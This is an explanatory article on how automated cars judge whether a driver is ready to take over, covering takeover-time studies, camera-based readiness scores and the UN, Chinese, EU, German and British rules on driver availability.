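Suppose, using invented parameters, that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the median is 2.5 seconds in one group and 4 seconds in a slower group. In the faster group, about two-thirds of responses take between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds.

| Time budget | Median 2.5 s | Median 4 s |
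|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 92% | 67% |
| 7 s | 98% | 87% |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 97% |

The medians differ by only 1.5 seconds, but when drivers have five seconds to take over, the slower group is late four times as often. Even ten seconds, a limit in UN rules for conditional automation, is too short for about 3% of the slower group's responses. Covering 99.9% of responses would take nearly 12 seconds for the faster group and 19 for the slower one.

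The assumed spread is realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. For a lognormal distribution, that ratio implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.48.

The table simplifies by keeping the median fixed as the budget grows, but real drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which tested budgets of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. If lengthening the budget from five to seven seconds raises the faster group's median to 3 seconds, about 95% respond in time instead of 98%. The extra time is still useful, particularly if drivers use it to check their mirrors.

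The example also shows why an average makes a poor safety standard. The 2025 paper on real-vehicle tests describes 2.72 seconds, the mean from Zhang and colleagues, as the generally accepted minimum for regaining control safely. With the spread assumed here, about 40% of responses take longer than that. When the cars in those tests were drifting out of their lane, they signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left it. That is far less than even the 2.72-second standard, and practically nobody in the example would respond in time.

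### Practice and expectation

Participants in these experiments know that a takeover request is coming, and many have just handled several. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took back control about a dozen times per drive. In the Delft experiments, each participant had nine takeovers, and the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A commuter might go for weeks without a request. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition. Because drivers take over about a second faster the second time, many published times are probably too short.

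Some researchers try to limit this. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, a 2025 experiment, varied the length of each drive between three and five minutes so that participants could not predict the request. But even five minutes is brief. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch an uneventful source for more than about half an hour, and a fallback user isn't trying to watch.

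Practice also complicates *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a driver's condition over the preceding days affects takeovers. Most of the 38 participants wore a wristband for a week and answered up to four short surveys a day about their mood, stress and sleep. The participants then responded to takeover requests in a simulator while doing an n-back task, having a phone conversation or doing nothing else. In some cases a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly, and in others the car came upon a crash.

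Takeover time, measured to the first steering, braking or accelerating input, was longest when a pedestrian appeared during a phone conversation. However, no difference between tasks was significant within either event, so the statistical comparisons don't support the researchers' conclusion that conversation generally delayed responses. All the significant differences were between the pedestrian and crash events. The pedestrian always came first, so drivers may have responded faster to the crash because they had just practised, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

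A follow-up, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that the hazard mattered more than the secondary task. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres in response to pedestrians, and responded faster and more steadily to crashes. The weak effect of the tasks is at least consistent with the meta-analysis, in which mental load made no clear difference to takeover time but holding a device did.

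In the week of wristband data, heart-rate variability during sleep was a stable personal trait, with differences between people accounting for 82% of its variation. Self-rated sleep quality changed much more from day to day. Hakiminejad and colleagues did not test whether either measure was related to takeover time, so it is still unknown whether the data can predict a bad takeover.

### Simulators and real roads

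Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Because a simulated crash cannot hurt anyone, participants may respond more slowly or swerve more readily than they would on a road. Eriksson's thesis describes a check on this, in which 12 drivers received the same takeover requests in a Tesla on two English motorways. He concluded that the simulator had relative validity, meaning that effects there are similar in direction and relative size to those on the road. This supports using simulators to find out whether reading slows drivers down, but gives less support to the exact takeover times measured in them.

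Manufacturers' road data are less reassuring than they look. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of the field, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. According to Eriksson's thesis, Google's test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds. But Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to supervise a prototype, and a commuter reading a magazine is unlikely to take over as quickly.

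### Sleeping drivers and missing responses

An average takeover time can include only drivers who took over. Zhang and colleagues note that studies left out participants who never reacted, so the published means are too low. Eriksson's thesis cites a 1997 simulator experiment in which more than a third of drivers did not regain control after adaptive cruise control failed. The lognormal example also leaves out such drivers, because it assumes that everyone responds eventually. If 2% of drivers are asleep and never wake up, no time budget can raise the success rate above 98%.

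Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied drivers who do wake up. Their 24 participants slept no more than about four hours the night before, then came to a simulator in the evening and napped in a reclined seat for up to an hour while the car drove itself. The car then raised the backrest, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. Afterwards they drove manually through a town.

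Drivers who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors than when they had stayed awake, but their takeover times were not significantly longer. Those who woke from the lightest stage of sleep had the clearest increase in takeover time. Measuring only takeover time would therefore make light sleep look more dangerous than deeper sleep.

After drivers woke from deeper sleep, brain recordings still showed the slow activity typical of sleep, and heart rates were raised, which the researchers attribute to stress. They advise against waking drivers from deeper sleep unless there is enough time for them to recover before they take over. To follow this advice, a car must be able to detect that the driver is asleep before a takeover is needed.

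## Scoring driver readiness from cabin cameras

A car can measure a driver's takeover time only after the driver has taken over, so it needs an estimate beforehand to choose between asking the driver to resume control and pulling over by itself. A camera pointed at the driver is the obvious source for that estimate. Researchers have trained software to estimate readiness from such footage, either as a continuous score or as a binary "ready" or "not ready".

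Graded and binary models both learn from examples, so someone first has to judge how ready the driver in each example was, which is harder than building the software.

### The Observable Readiness Index

In *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) developed a readiness score that several later studies have built on. They filmed 11 drivers in a Tesla Model S that was steering itself on Californian freeways. Some drivers were vigilant, while others chatted, drank or used a phone. Deo and Trivedi call the car conditionally autonomous, but using Tesla's system counts as supervised driving.

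The researchers turned the footage into scores in four steps:

1. They cut it into 260 clips of 30 seconds, a little over two hours in all.
2. Five people who knew Tesla's system rated the driver's readiness to take over from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for every two seconds of video. All five rated the same 20 clips, and two of them rated each of the other 240.
3. They corrected for strict and lenient raters. One rater rarely gave more than 3, while another mostly gave 3 to 5. The researchers used the 20 shared clips to see where a rating ranked among that rater's own scores, then replaced it with the average score at the same rank in everyone's pooled ratings. A strict rater's 3 could therefore become a 4.
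4. They averaged the corrected ratings and interpolated between them, which gave a smoothly varying value for every video frame.

That value is the Observable Readiness Index. To check how well the raters agreed, Deo and Trivedi modelled each rating as

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is the effect of clip $i$, $c_j$ is the strictness or leniency of rater $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. If $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the last three terms, then

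$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Consistency is high if the raters' scores rise and fall together. Agreement also requires them to give similar numbers.

| | 20 shared clips, before → after correction | Other 240 clips, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.584 → 0.580 | 0.608 → 0.637 |
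| Agreement | 0.415 → 0.582 | 0.517 → 0.627 |
| Reliability of the raters' average | 0.780 → 0.874 | 0.682 → 0.772 |

These figures imply that, on the shared clips, differences in strictness between raters caused about 29% of the variation in the original ratings. The correction removed nearly all of this, as expected, because it forces every rater's scores into the same range. It could not remove the noise, which accounted for about 42% of the variation in the corrected ratings. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this noise, and the reliability of both averages is good by a common guideline (0.75 to 0.9).

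### Teaching a network to imitate the raters

Deo and Trivedi then trained software to reproduce the index. Image-recognition programs and distance sensors first reduced each frame to a list of numbers: the likely direction of the driver's gaze among nine zones, the position and activity of the hands, any object in them, the position of the upper body, and the distance from foot to pedals. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence while retaining information from its other steps, took in the last two seconds of these numbers. For each frame $t$ it produced a rating $r_t$ and an importance $a_t$, and the final score was a weighted average:

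$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}}.$$

The weights let a split-second interaction with a phone count for more than the attentive frames around it.

The network's score differed from the index by an average of 0.449 points on 56 clips from drives that were not in its training data.

| Information given to the network | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Feet only | 1.001 |
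| Body pose only | 0.823 |
| Gaze only | 0.581 |
| Hands only | 0.572 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.457 |
| All four | 0.449 |

Hand and gaze data accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy, and combining them reduced the errors each produced alone. When a driver held a bottle but watched the road, the gaze-only version scored readiness too high and the hands-only version scored it too low, while the combined version came close to the raters' scores. Ratings were much lower when the driver held a phone or tablet, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that holding a device delays a takeover by more than a second.

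The hands may have ranked as important partly because the raters watched views of the driver's body and feet, not the close-up of the face, which probably made hands easier to judge than eyes. The ranking also depends on the cameras. Greer, Deo and colleagues (2023), from Trivedi's group, tried new camera positions in *Safe Control Transitions* and found that gaze alone worked best and that adding hand data made the predictions worse. Two of their four cameras did not capture the hands, and the other two often captured only part of them.

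Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024), in *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, estimated readiness from the driver's face alone. Two raters scored 15 short clips on the same five-point scale, and the software's average error was 0.363, compared with 0.385 using only gaze data and 0.934 using only head direction.

That looks better than Deo and Trivedi's result, but the data set had only about three minutes of video, and the people in it had been told to look at particular parts of the cabin. The raters marked drivers down for looking at the mirrors, apparently because the drivers stared at them for so long. The average error also depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. It was 0.363 with four rounds of training and testing, but 0.542 with five.

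### Driver-Net: ready or not

*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) uses a binary classifier instead. Thirty people drove in the University of Leeds simulator while three cameras filmed them from the front, the side and over the shoulder. The data set contains 540 clips from each camera. Two expert reviewers judged whether the driver was ready at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a takeover request, and labelled about 60% as not ready. Rezaei and Azarmi trained the classifier to predict these labels from the last 1.6 seconds of video.

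The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 95.8%, but its tables give 95.1% for the main test and 95.4% for cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves as the test set in turn. The 95.8% may be a mistake, since it matches a precision figure in the cross-validation table.

The main test was probably easier than it sounds. The paper counts each camera's clip as a separate video and reports that 654 of the 1,620 videos, and 50.16% of the training videos, were "ready". If the percentage refers to all 1,222 training videos, only 41 of the 398 test videos were "ready", and a program that always answered "not ready" would have been right 90% of the time. Cross-validation is better evidence because that program would score only about 60% on the whole data set.

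Neither 1,222 nor 398 is a multiple of three, so different views of at least one moment must appear in both the training and the test set. If this happened often, Driver-Net may have scored well partly by recognising moments from its training data.

Rezaei and Azarmi criticise earlier work for overlooking that driver readiness develops gradually, and observe that drivers typically take more than 1.6 seconds to turn their attention back from another task. They suggest that future research score readiness continuously.

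### What the car does with a score

A continuous score keeps information that a yes-or-no answer discards. A car could give a driver who scores 2.5 an earlier warning than one who scores 4.5, or react to a falling score before it gets too low. The probability that a classifier usually calculates before giving its answer can't replace this score, because a 60% probability of "ready" means that the reviewers would probably have called the driver ready, not that the driver is 60% ready.

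Binary labels have the advantage that reviewers need to make only one distinction and the car can act on the answer directly. A score also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 3, an average error of 0.449 would make the car's decisions unreliable for drivers who score between about 2.5 and 3.5.

Judging an unready driver ready might cause a crash, whereas judging a ready driver unready might cause an unnecessary stop. Overall accuracy and average error do not distinguish between these mistakes, so Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, recommends examining false predictions of readiness alongside average accuracy.

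### What eyes, hearts and brains can reveal

Cameras and other sensors can detect several further signs of a driver's state. The table draws on two reviews, *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021) and *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024).

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
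|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | Visual attention | Misses a driver who is lost in thought |
| Eyelid closure and blinks | Drowsiness | Misses distraction in a driver who is wide awake |
| Pupil size | Mental workload, arousal | Also changes with the light |
| Heart rate, skin conductance | Stress, workload, arousal | Cannot identify the cause |
| Brain activity | Alertness, mental workload | Requires sensors on the head |
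| Hands and posture | Physical ability to reach the controls | Reveals little about understanding |

Eyelid closure is the most common measure of fatigue. It is usually expressed as the percentage of time the eyes are closed, and an ordinary camera can record it. Deo and Trivedi consider electrical recordings the most accurate measure of brain activity, but too intrusive for consumer cars.

Gaze can be an ambiguous sign of readiness even when the camera tracks it perfectly. In the clips that Kazemi and colleagues used, sideways eye movement was about three times as variable at the lowest readiness rating as at the highest. But drivers who are deep in thought also tend to stare straight ahead, so a driver with a steady gaze may be concentrating on the road or thinking about something else.

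Bodily signals are hard to interpret too. In their simulator experiment on secondary tasks, Azimi and colleagues also recorded skin conductance, heart rate and blood oxygenation at the front of the brain. Mental effort normally raises brain oxygenation, but in some conditions oxygenation was lower when drivers had a second task. The researchers suggest that driving and the second task competed for the brain's limited resources. Heart-rate variability did not differ significantly between tasks overall.

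Drivers with a second task also had fewer bursts of skin conductance, which the researchers interpret as a reduced bodily response. But the number per minute did not differ significantly, so the lower count may only mean that some recordings were shorter. A car that treated strong bodily signals as proof of distraction would have performed poorly in this experiment.

### Looking ready and being ready

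The main weakness of the Observable Readiness Index is that it records how ready a driver looks to other people. Deo and Trivedi did not check whether drivers with high scores took over better. Even raters who agree well with each other may share the same mistaken idea of what a ready driver looks like. Driver-Net has the same weakness, since its labels also come from people watching videos.

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that observers can easily misjudge a mental state, and that nobody can reliably validate a model of readiness without an objective standard to compare it with.

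The alternative is to define readiness by the takeover that follows. AAA Foundation (2023) uses the term for behaviour, bodily signals and other factors that predict a successful takeover. Hakiminejad and colleagues use takeover time as the measure. Kazemi and colleagues describe a simulator study by Braunagel and colleagues in which software predicted takeover readiness for 81 participants with 79% accuracy from traffic complexity and the driver's gaze and secondary task. According to Deo and Trivedi, the study's labels came from the quality of the takeovers.

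The DeepTake software of Pakdamanian and colleagues also learns from takeovers. *DeepTake* (2020) reports 96% accuracy in predicting whether the driver would respond, 93% for the speed of the takeover and 83% for its quality, which arguably matters most for safety.

Takeover outcomes are more objective labels than observers' impressions, but they depend on the difficulty of the situation as well as the driver's readiness. An unready driver may take over clumsily on an empty road without crashing, and a well-prepared one may crash in a harder situation. Each takeover also provides only one result, while observers can rate every two seconds of an ordinary journey. Most takeover data come from simulators because researchers cannot safely create emergencies for distracted drivers in traffic.

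Feng distinguishes between seeing the road, making sense of it, wanting to step in and being able to drive, and notes that these develop at different speeds. The first touch of a control is therefore incomplete evidence of readiness. *Driver-WM* (2026) similarly argues against reducing readiness to a single score or takeover time, because of two drivers with the same predicted time, one may regain control smoothly while the other hesitates or overcorrects. Its software instead predicts the driver's posture, hand movements and attention, so that a car could compare how the driver would respond to different manoeuvres.

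### Do the scores predict takeovers?

Trivedi's group has tested its own index against real takeovers. Greer and colleagues used data from more than 100 people in a Tesla on a test track in Iowa. The car drove at 30 mph while each person did tasks such as texting, reading or counting coins. It then issued a takeover request and switched off its automation at the same moment. The researchers measured the largest change in speed and the largest deviation from the centre of the lane over the next five seconds.

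The index correlated very weakly with both measures. Drivers with lower scores tended to deviate more, as one would expect, but the researchers call the link inconclusive. They also describe the index as an effective predictor of takeover time, but don't give a correlation between the two.

This result is disappointing for the index, although the test was not ideal. Some drivers braked to a halt, which counted as a large change in speed even if they did it safely. The track also had no traffic, so unready drivers had few chances to make a mistake. The averages for each task were more encouraging, as speed changed less after attentive driving or talking to a passenger than after texting, reading or sitting with eyes closed. The kind of task may therefore be informative even if the index is of little use for judging an individual takeover.

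Drivers' own ratings of their readiness have done better in at least one experiment. Kazemi and colleagues cite a simulator study by Kim and colleagues in which higher readiness was associated with faster takeovers and better control of the car. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that the drivers rated themselves, and that a car's monitoring system cannot observe such ratings directly.

### Choosing a threshold from the risk of a crash

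Gonçalves and colleagues propose a way to set a readiness threshold without asking observers. In their model, a driver gathers evidence about the situation after a takeover request and responds when the total reaches 1. The total starts at $r$, the driver's readiness, which is calculated from signals such as gaze and blinks. If the evidence grows by $\mu$ per second on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$, the total after $t$ seconds follows a bell curve with mean $r + \mu t$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{t}$.

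They call a driver ready if the chance of responding within the time budget is at least 99%, a level they take from a car-industry standard for functional safety. The lowest acceptable readiness is then

$$r_{\min} = 1 - \mu t + 2.33\,\sigma\sqrt{t}.$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $\mu$ is 0.3 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. A three-second budget requires a readiness of about 0.50, a four-second budget 0.27, and a five-second budget 0.02. A driver with a readiness of 0.3 would be ready for an emergency that allows four seconds but not for one that allows three. The model combines a graded measure with a binary rule, but the threshold depends on the situation, so a camera pointed only at the driver cannot determine it.

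Gonçalves and colleagues tested the model on 56 simulator takeovers, in which a car ahead braked hard and drivers had three seconds to avoid it. The model correctly predicted whether the driver would crash in 88.5% of its simulated outcomes. However, the published counts imply that always predicting "no crash" would have been right about 85% of the time, and that the model missed more than half of the crashes, even though it had been fitted to the same 56 takeovers. The researchers present the trial as a proof of concept and do not consider the model suitable for real-time use in cars.

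### When the car prompts the driver

All of these methods assume that the car only observes the driver, but newer systems may also talk to the driver. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance might mean that the driver understands the situation, or only that the driver is doing as asked.

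Prompting may still be worthwhile, since it can direct the driver's eyes to the hazard. But it also changes the behaviour from which the software estimates readiness. Software trained on drivers who looked up without being prompted may overestimate the readiness of those who look up because the car told them to. Feng suggests testing prompts against separate measures of whether the driver understood the scene and could then control the car. Asking more questions would give more evidence of understanding, but each one takes time and attention the driver needs for the takeover.

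## Rules for deciding whether a driver is available

Regulators have had to set thresholds for driver readiness before researchers agreed on how to measure it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets them for automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation that drives a car along a motorway without driver input. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 59 parties to the UN's vehicle agreement apply the regulation.

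The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing streams of traffic.

Regulation 171 (text on EUR-Lex), which covers supervised driving, accepts that the system might not follow every traffic rule and treats the driver's involvement as making up for this. Under Regulation 157, the system itself must obey the traffic rules and manage all situations, including its own failures. The driver's main remaining job is to respond to the car's takeover requests.

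### Turning several signals into one answer

The car first checks that the driver is present. It must issue a takeover request if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt.

A sleeping driver would pass both checks, so the car must also monitor whether the driver is available. The regulation gives four examples of criteria: blinking, eye closure, conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver operates. The driver counts as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. This reduces several continuous signals to one answer in four steps:

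1. A sensor records a continuous signal, such as how far the eyelids are open.
2. The manufacturer's threshold turns that signal into a yes-or-no event, such as a normal blink.
3. The event remains valid for up to 30 seconds.
4. The system counts the criteria with a valid event, and the driver is available if there are at least two.

If $a_i$ is the number of seconds since criterion $i$ last confirmed that the driver was available, then

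$$\text{available} \iff \#\{i : a_i \le 30\} \ge 2.$$

Whether a driver counts as available therefore depends on the second most recent sign of activity. Suppose a car monitors only blinking and movement. A driver who is blinking normally and last moved 29 seconds ago counts as available, but if they keep blinking and still don't move, they count as unavailable two seconds later.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the criteria and the thresholds in step 2 and must justify them to the technical service, the organisation that tests the car for the approval authority. The system may also class the driver as unavailable sooner than the rule requires.

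Once the driver is unavailable, or the car can no longer monitor two criteria, the car must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request, though it may do so sooner.

### One drowsy driver

Suppose a car monitors three criteria: the driver's blinking, head movement and use of the steering-wheel buttons. At 130 km/h, the driver falls asleep while watching a film on the built-in screen. In the table, the car is assumed to react as late as the regulation allows, then start to stop itself as soon as it is permitted to.

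| Time | Driver | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Presses a button on the wheel | Classes her as available |
| 5 s | Turns her head | Classes her as available |
| 12 s | Blinks for the last time and falls asleep | Classes her as available |
| 30 s | Asleep | Button press expires, which leaves two valid criteria |
| 35 s | Asleep | Head movement expires; car classes her as unavailable and gives a warning |
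| 50 s | Asleep | Issues a takeover request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration; stops the film |
| 54 s | Asleep | Strengthens the request, which must now include vibration |
| 60 s | Asleep | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| 69 s | Asleep | Comes to a standstill, after braking at 4 m/s² |

The driver sleeps for 38 seconds before the takeover request, and the car travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. A real car would probably react sooner, because a camera can detect closed eyes within a few seconds.

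The minimal risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the takeover request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The regulation doesn't set a deadline in seconds for starting the manoeuvre. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit if the car holds its speed until it brakes.

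The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If she doesn't, the system switches off once the car has stopped, and she can't use it again until she restarts the engine.

Suppose instead that the car detects roadworks 20 seconds into the example, when she is asleep but still counts as available. It must issue a takeover request at once, and can begin stopping ten seconds later. If a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane, the car has to stop behind it without her help. In the takeover-time experiments, by contrast, the simulated car hit the obstacle if the driver did nothing. Under Regulation 157, a late response should normally lead to a stop, so the car can tolerate some mistakes about whether the driver is available. But a stationary car is a hazard on a fast road, which is presumably why cars that drive above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes before stopping.

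The requirement to stop a film at the takeover request removes one distraction, but it covers only the car's own screens. A film on a phone can keep playing, even though handheld devices delay takeovers.

### How many signals to monitor

The rule requires two confirmations, but a car may monitor more than two criteria, and the number it monitors affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each criterion has, over 30 seconds, a 90% chance of confirming that an awake driver is available and a 10% chance of wrongly confirming that a sleeping driver is. If the criteria err independently, the error rates are as follows.

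| Criteria monitored | Awake driver classed as unavailable | Sleeping driver classed as available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5.2% |

Each extra criterion gives both awake and sleeping drivers another way to pass. A manufacturer may want to add criteria to avoid annoying customers with false warnings, and the technical service has reason to check how they affect the last column.

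These figures are invented, and real errors are not independent. Sunglasses can hide both blinking and eye closure, so a car that relies on those two criteria may lose both at once. It would then have to warn the driver, even an alert one, because it could no longer monitor two criteria. If the software misclassified a nodding head as a conscious movement, the car could treat a drowsy driver as available.

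The 30-second window also misses short lapses. A driver who repeatedly dozes for five seconds, then blinks and shifts in the seat, can still be classed as available throughout. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, regulators working on drowsiness warnings have discussed requiring detection of microsleeps (very short episodes of sleep) as a separate safety-critical event.

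### The attentiveness test

An available driver need not be watching the road. When the driver tries to take control, Regulation 157 applies a separate test of attentiveness, which requires only one of three things:

- The driver's gaze is mainly on the road ahead.
- The driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors.
- The driver's head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task.

To override the automatic steering, the driver has to turn the wheel with enough force for long enough. The manufacturer sets both thresholds and must vary them with the driver's attentiveness, among other things. The regulation doesn't specify how, but presumably an attentive driver should need less force than someone who slumps against the wheel. Regulation 171's limit of 50 newtons, by contrast, applies regardless of where the driver is looking.

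The test also applies when the driver responds to a takeover request just by taking hold of the wheel. The system then switches off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. If the woman in the example woke at 56 seconds and grabbed the wheel while looking for her phone, the car would keep driving.

The driver can also take over without a check of their eyes by using the off switch, braking or accelerating, provided they have a hand on the wheel or are otherwise in control of the steering. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. These methods are useful if the camera fails, but they also let a driver who isn't looking at the road take over.

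The car can also restrict the driver's ability to override it. If it detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. The statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system "at any time" is therefore too broad. The restrictions are reasonable when a driver wakes in alarm and swerves towards the next lane, but they would be harmful if the car wrongly detected a risk and suppressed a correct manoeuvre.

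### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations also cover systems that need a person as a fallback. Because countries belong to different treaties, the forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law, and a country that decides not to incorporate it must tell the forum why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

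Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The rules differ for features that need a fallback user and features that do not. For the first kind, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. If no fallback user is available or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

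Regulation 157 specifies its sequence in seconds, but the new rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits a regulation that covers everything from motorway cars to driverless buses, because a single 30-second window would hardly work for all of them. But it leaves more room for disagreement over what counts as ready.

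Under the adopted text, the user has to be "suitably engaged" before the handover is complete, which apparently involves touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed a stricter test, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls, so touching the wheel from a reclined seat would presumably not be enough. The user would also have to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control, which is the condition that comes closest to testing whether the driver can drive and doesn't just look ready.

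They also proposed that the car should abandon the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the user is still not suitably engaged when time runs out. Other proposals would require the car to escalate its warnings and to turn off its own entertainment when a handover starts. Regulation 157 already requires both, so the newer rules are less specific than the older one in these respects.

The meaning of "looking at the road" depends on the rule. An April proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) defined the area relevant to driving as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Regulation 171 excludes the dashboard, so a glance at the speedometer could count as attentive under the proposal but not under Regulation 171.

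A related proposal concerns cars that need no fallback user but still have a steering wheel. A passenger might ask to drive, and some regulators feared that manufacturers would read the text as requiring the car to grant every such request. Under the proposal, the car could begin the handover only if it assessed the passenger as available, so the passenger would have override authority only while the car assessed them as ready to use it.

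### China and the European Union

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published in August 2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper. The standard also requires manufacturers to explain to users what the system can do and when the user's role changes. Inspectors assess a safety dossier and the results of track, road and simulator tests, as they do under the UN rules.

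"Ability to take over" is a stricter requirement than "availability" if regulators take it literally, because a person may be awake and buckled in but too confused to drive. The standard's effect will depend on how manufacturers define that ability and what evidence inspectors accept.

Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU have had to include a distraction warning system (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). This makes cabin cameras and other direct monitoring common even in cars without automation. But the system only has to warn a distracted driver, which is easier than deciding whether someone can take over.

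### Ready to perceive, or in charge

Vehicle regulations specify what the car must check, while national law sets the driver's duties. Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system drives, as long as they remain "wahrnehmungsbereit", or ready to perceive. They must notice enough to resume control without delay when the system prompts them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer apply. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares legal frameworks, German law still calls this person the driver (*Fahrzeugführer*).

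The duty to stay perceptive is binary, but perceptiveness comes in degrees. Reading email is probably acceptable, but sleeping is not, because a sleeping driver cannot notice obvious circumstances. Wearing noise-cancelling headphones is harder to classify. The Act sets no limit in seconds, so a court may have to decide after a crash whether the driver was perceptive enough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new legal status, "user-in-charge", for the person in the driver's seat while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The company named in the authorisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the car's behaviour and may face civil sanctions.

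The immunity covers only offences that arise from the manner of driving, so the user-in-charge can still be liable for other matters, such as a lack of insurance. It also ends if that person has not taken control by the end of the period given in a takeover request. The full authorisation regime has not yet begun, and according to *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026), the government still has to write the secondary legislation.

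If a tyre burst and the car shook violently but issued no takeover request, a German driver might have to act because the problem was obvious, but a British user-in-charge would not have to. China's terminology standard is closer to the German approach, since its fallback user must be able to recognise an evident vehicle failure as well as a takeover request.

The British approach comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the bodies that advise on law reform. Their joint report of 2022 concluded that a person in a self-driving car does not need to monitor it, only to remain receptive to a takeover request. They had three main reasons for drawing a clear line between driver assistance and self-driving:

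- The person's legal position changes at that line, from being responsible for how the car drives to being immune from prosecution for it.
- People are bad at passively monitoring a machine, so a duty to half-watch the road would be hard to fulfil.
- It is unrealistic to expect someone who isn't watching the road to respond to a burst tyre or a road-closure sign without a request.

In return, the Commissions called for the request to be a clear signal to more than one of the senses and to give the person enough time to become aware of the situation.

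### Is a clear line worth the mistakes?

The strongest practical argument for binary rules is that people can test them. An inspector can unbuckle a seat belt, close both eyes and time the car's response, and someone in another country can repeat the test and expect the same result. This matters when countries accept each other's approvals. Countries would have to agree on a scale and a threshold before they could test a readiness score this way.

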